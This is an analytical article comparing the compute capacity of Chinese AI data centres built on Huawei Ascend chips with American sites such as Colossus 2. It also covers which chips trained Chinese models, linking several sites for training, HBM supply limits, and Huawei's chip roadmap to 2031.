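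The difference in computing per megawatt comes from the chips. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each needs around 2.2 kilowatts of IT power, about 40% more than a 910C at Horinger, but does 3.3 times as much arithmetic. Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, can make smaller transistors than Huawei can get in China, and smaller transistors use less energy per operation. Chip design matters too, since Amazon's site has a third less computing per megawatt than Colossus 2 even though Amazon can also use TSMC.

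In practice, the gap is probably wider for training. Tech Buzz China estimates that one Nvidia GB300 trains as fast as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs, because large Ascend clusters lose more time to communication and failures. By that measure, Horinger has 2 to 3% of the training capacity of Colossus 2. For inference, one GB300 matches about three to five 910Cs, which would give Horinger 5 to 8% of Colossus 2's capacity.

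Horinger is about two years behind the world's largest AI data centers in size. According to Epoch AI, the largest in August 2024 was a Google site in Nebraska with 80,000 H100e, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Chinese companies may be able to rent larger sites abroad than they have at home. Epoch AI lists a 473 MW campus in Johor, Malaysia, more than twice the size of Bayin.

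### Which chips trained Chinese models

Until recently, Chinese developers trained nearly all their models on Western chips. Epoch AI found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

DeepSeek's first serious attempt to switch from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips failed. According to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and Reuters reported that the company had used Ascends for some of the training. That could mean pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or one of the later stages, which take less computing.

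According to a leaked transcript of a private question session with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. The remarks are secondhand, but Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated that the investor discussions had become public, which suggests the transcript is at least partly genuine.

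Tech Buzz China concludes that 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips would be enough for DeepSeek's inference and much of its later-stage training. The later stages consist largely of having the model write many answers and scoring them, which uses chips much as inference does. The transcript therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips.

Meituan, a food delivery company, makes the strongest public claim about training on domestic chips. *LongCat-2.0*, its official description of the model, states that the full training run used "AI ASIC superpods", which are large linked groups of specialized AI chips. Meituan said it used 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The company says it trained the model from scratch, which is much harder than the further training of an existing model that earlier claims about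 domestic chips often involved.

Meituan didn't name the chip. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that many observers infer it was the 910C. Tech Buzz China disagrees, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. The 910C has 128 gigabytes and the 910B has 64.

Both clues would fit if Meituan counted each 910C as two chips. Each 910C has two dies that share 128 gigabytes of memory, or 64 each. Meituan also describes superpods of up to 48 machines, and 48 servers with eight 910Cs each would hold 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix. If Meituan did count this way, the cluster would have about 25,000 910Cs, a quarter as many as Horinger.

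The claim is plausible with either chip. Tech Buzz China estimates that the run would have taken 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan itself describes "millions" of chip-days, so the run was probably a little longer. Meituan also reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model, which would be impressive for a cluster of this size. But it hasn't published the cluster's utilization or failure rate, and LongCat performs well below the leading models.

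Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend chips. Moonshot and DeepSeek still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs, according to Tech Buzz China. There is no good public evidence of which campuses these companies used to train their models. VNET says Bayin handles training-related work but doesn't name a model.

### Whether several sites can replace a large one

A developer could try to make up for small campuses by linking them. The simplest method gives each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. After each step, the sites exchange the corrections they have calculated, average them and update their copies. Other methods split the model between chips. These chips have to exchange data many times within each step, so they need to be close together.

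China's best-known project for linking data centers is the Future Network Test Facility, a fiber-optic network that opened on December 3, 2025 and connects 40 cities across about 2,000 km. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data center services company Introl, cites Chinese media reports that data centers on the network can work together with 98% of the efficiency of a single one. The network's director, Liu Yunjie, said that each step in training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take more than 20 seconds longer without it.

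Bandwidth is a bigger constraint than distance, since a signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through fiber. In one test, the network moved 72 terabytes in under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second. For a model with 300 billion parameters, one set of corrections at 16 bits each is 600 gigabytes, which would take 48 seconds to send at that speed. Steps of 16 seconds would therefore require a faster connection, heavy compression or less frequent exchanges.

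The sites could, for example, exchange corrections only once every few hundred steps. That would reduce network traffic, but the copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and the model might learn less from the same data. Introl doesn't say which method Liu's team used or how many chips took part, so the 98% figure is weak evidence that the network could support a leading model's training run.

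American companies are also working on training across several campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes this as a growing focus for the industry and gives Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as examples.

Linking sites also wouldn't close much of the gap. The five Chinese campuses in the table have 337,000 H100e in total, or 30% of Colossus 2. They have different owners and use several kinds of chip, and Tech Buzz China finds little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across chips from several makers. Horinger and Bayin would be easier to link if both use 910Cs. Together they would provide about 204,000 H100e, a useful increase for a developer who could rent both, but still less than a fifth of the largest American site.

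### Power or chips

Some analysts think China's main advantages are its electricity and how fast it builds. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a large American data center takes about three years to build, while China "can build a hospital in a weekend". He also said China has twice as much energy as the United States.

Liao adds in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* that Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them with optical cables to work like one machine, a strategy that comparisons of single chips overlook. Huawei's CloudMatrix system has 1.7 times the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack and 3.6 times the memory. Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and is due in the last quarter of 2026. Liao admits that the approach uses more energy and hasn't yet been proven in training a leading model.

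Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity.

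| Huawei chips expected in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The processors themselves are less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that Ascends need at most 20,000 wafers a month, and forecast that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, would have 60,000 a month of advanced capacity in 2026.

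Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large linked systems, but has doubts about the newest ones. In CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. A SuperPoD can't do that for 8,192 chips, so data traveling between distant chips has to share connections that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows a training run.

The evidence on Huawei's software is mixed. The failed R2 run shows how hard its tools were to use, but LongCat suggests that a determined company can now use them successfully. Epoch AI itself argues that the shortage could help Huawei in the long run, because Chinese developers have to use its chips and will find the faults.

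Chip supply, rather than electricity, is probably the limit for now. At the power per chip that Epoch AI's Horinger estimates imply, all of Huawei's Ascend chips made in 2026 would need about 2.6 GW of IT power, or 3.6 GW with cooling. Rystad Energy expects China to add 8 GW of data centers that year, so China could power all of those chips with less than half of its new capacity.

The measured sites also don't show a clear Chinese lead in building speed. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had its first 239 MW running less than eight months later. The first building took about 15 months at Bayin and 20 at Horinger, while Envision built its first phase in under a year. SpaceXAI saved time by using an existing building and installing gas turbines for power.

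Power could matter more later. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the chips Nvidia produces in 2026 would need about 20 GW of IT power, which is hard to find in the United States. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030 if American power runs short and China learns to make the most advanced chipmaking machines. The commenter expects China to stay well behind in the near term, because Huawei's system gives about half as much computing for the money and American companies invest four to five times as much.

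Huawei's newer chips may also be more power-efficient. Tech Buzz China estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, while the older 910C uses about three times as much. If that holds in real use, Huawei's higher electricity use would mostly be limited to its older chips and to training.

### Huawei's roadmap to 2031

Huawei plans to double the speed of its AI chips in each of the next two generations. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, would roughly match one Nvidia H100, and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would match about two. The 970 would be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

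Total output is a separate question, and depends mostly on memory. Epoch AI's estimates are as follows.

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 H100e | Less than 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million H100e | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million H100e | About 11% |
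| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million H100e | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The first two rows don't mean that Huawei's production will stay flat. Only a small part of the 2026 total uses Chinese HBM, so reaching a million H100e with Chinese HBM alone would require a huge increase in its supply. Epoch AI calls the smuggling case implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. The 2030 case is a rough calculation that assumes Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold in four years.

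By 2028, Huawei's shortage of memory should ease and the speed of its chips should become the larger problem. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, but Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. The gap looks smaller for inference, because Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by how fast the chips can move data to and from memory.

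SMIC probably can't make much smaller transistors before 2031, so Huawei plans to stack layers of processor, a method it calls LogicFolding. It will use the method first in phone chips and then in an Ascend chip in 2030. It aims to match the transistor density of a much more advanced manufacturing process by 2031.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are so large. A 137-square-millimeter phone chip might have no defects 70% of the time, but at the same defect density, an 800-square-millimeter AI chip would have none only 12% of the time. If Huawei stacks two layers without testing them first, both layers would be good in about half of the phone chips but only about 1% of the AI chips. Nvidia also expects to stack its processors and could start in 2028. Meeting Huawei's 2031 target would greatly improve on its current chips, but may not close the gap with Nvidia.

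### What could make the 2027–2028 projections wrong

Epoch AI projects 388,000 H100e for Bayin in September 2027, 141,000 for Horinger in February 2028 and 151,000 for Wuhu once its current expansion is finished. Together the three campuses would hold 680,000 H100e, compared with 257,000 now.

Bayin's projection is the least certain, because reaching it would take about 350,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 in 2026, using the last of the stockpiled memory, so this one campus would need about four-fifths of them.

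Memory production could change the projections in either direction. Horinger's next building and DeepSeek's reported plan to install 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia both depend on the 950DT, which needs HBM. DeepSeek's plan alone would take half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. If CXMT increases production faster than expected, both projects could get their chips sooner. If it falls behind, Huawei will have to choose between customers. Wuhu depends less on HBM because most of its new chips would be 950PRs, which don't need it.

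Legal imports could have a larger effect than anything Huawei does. The roughly 600,000 H200s that were in Hong Kong in November equal about 600,000 H100e, almost twice the combined capacity of the five campuses. They would need about 830 MW of IT power, which China could probably find in halls already built. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, American rules require buyers to use these chips inside China, but Beijing has told companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad. Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips, and large imports are unlikely unless one of the governments changes its position.

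Construction delays would lower the totals, and Epoch AI already allows for a delay of a few months at Bayin. Changes in the assumed chips can matter even more. On November 6, Epoch AI cut its projections for Horinger from 168,000 to 141,000 H100e and for Wuhu from 222,000 to 151,000, though it hardly changed their projected power. American projections can change just as much. A week earlier, Epoch AI had cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e, a reduction about twice the projected total for all three Chinese campuses.
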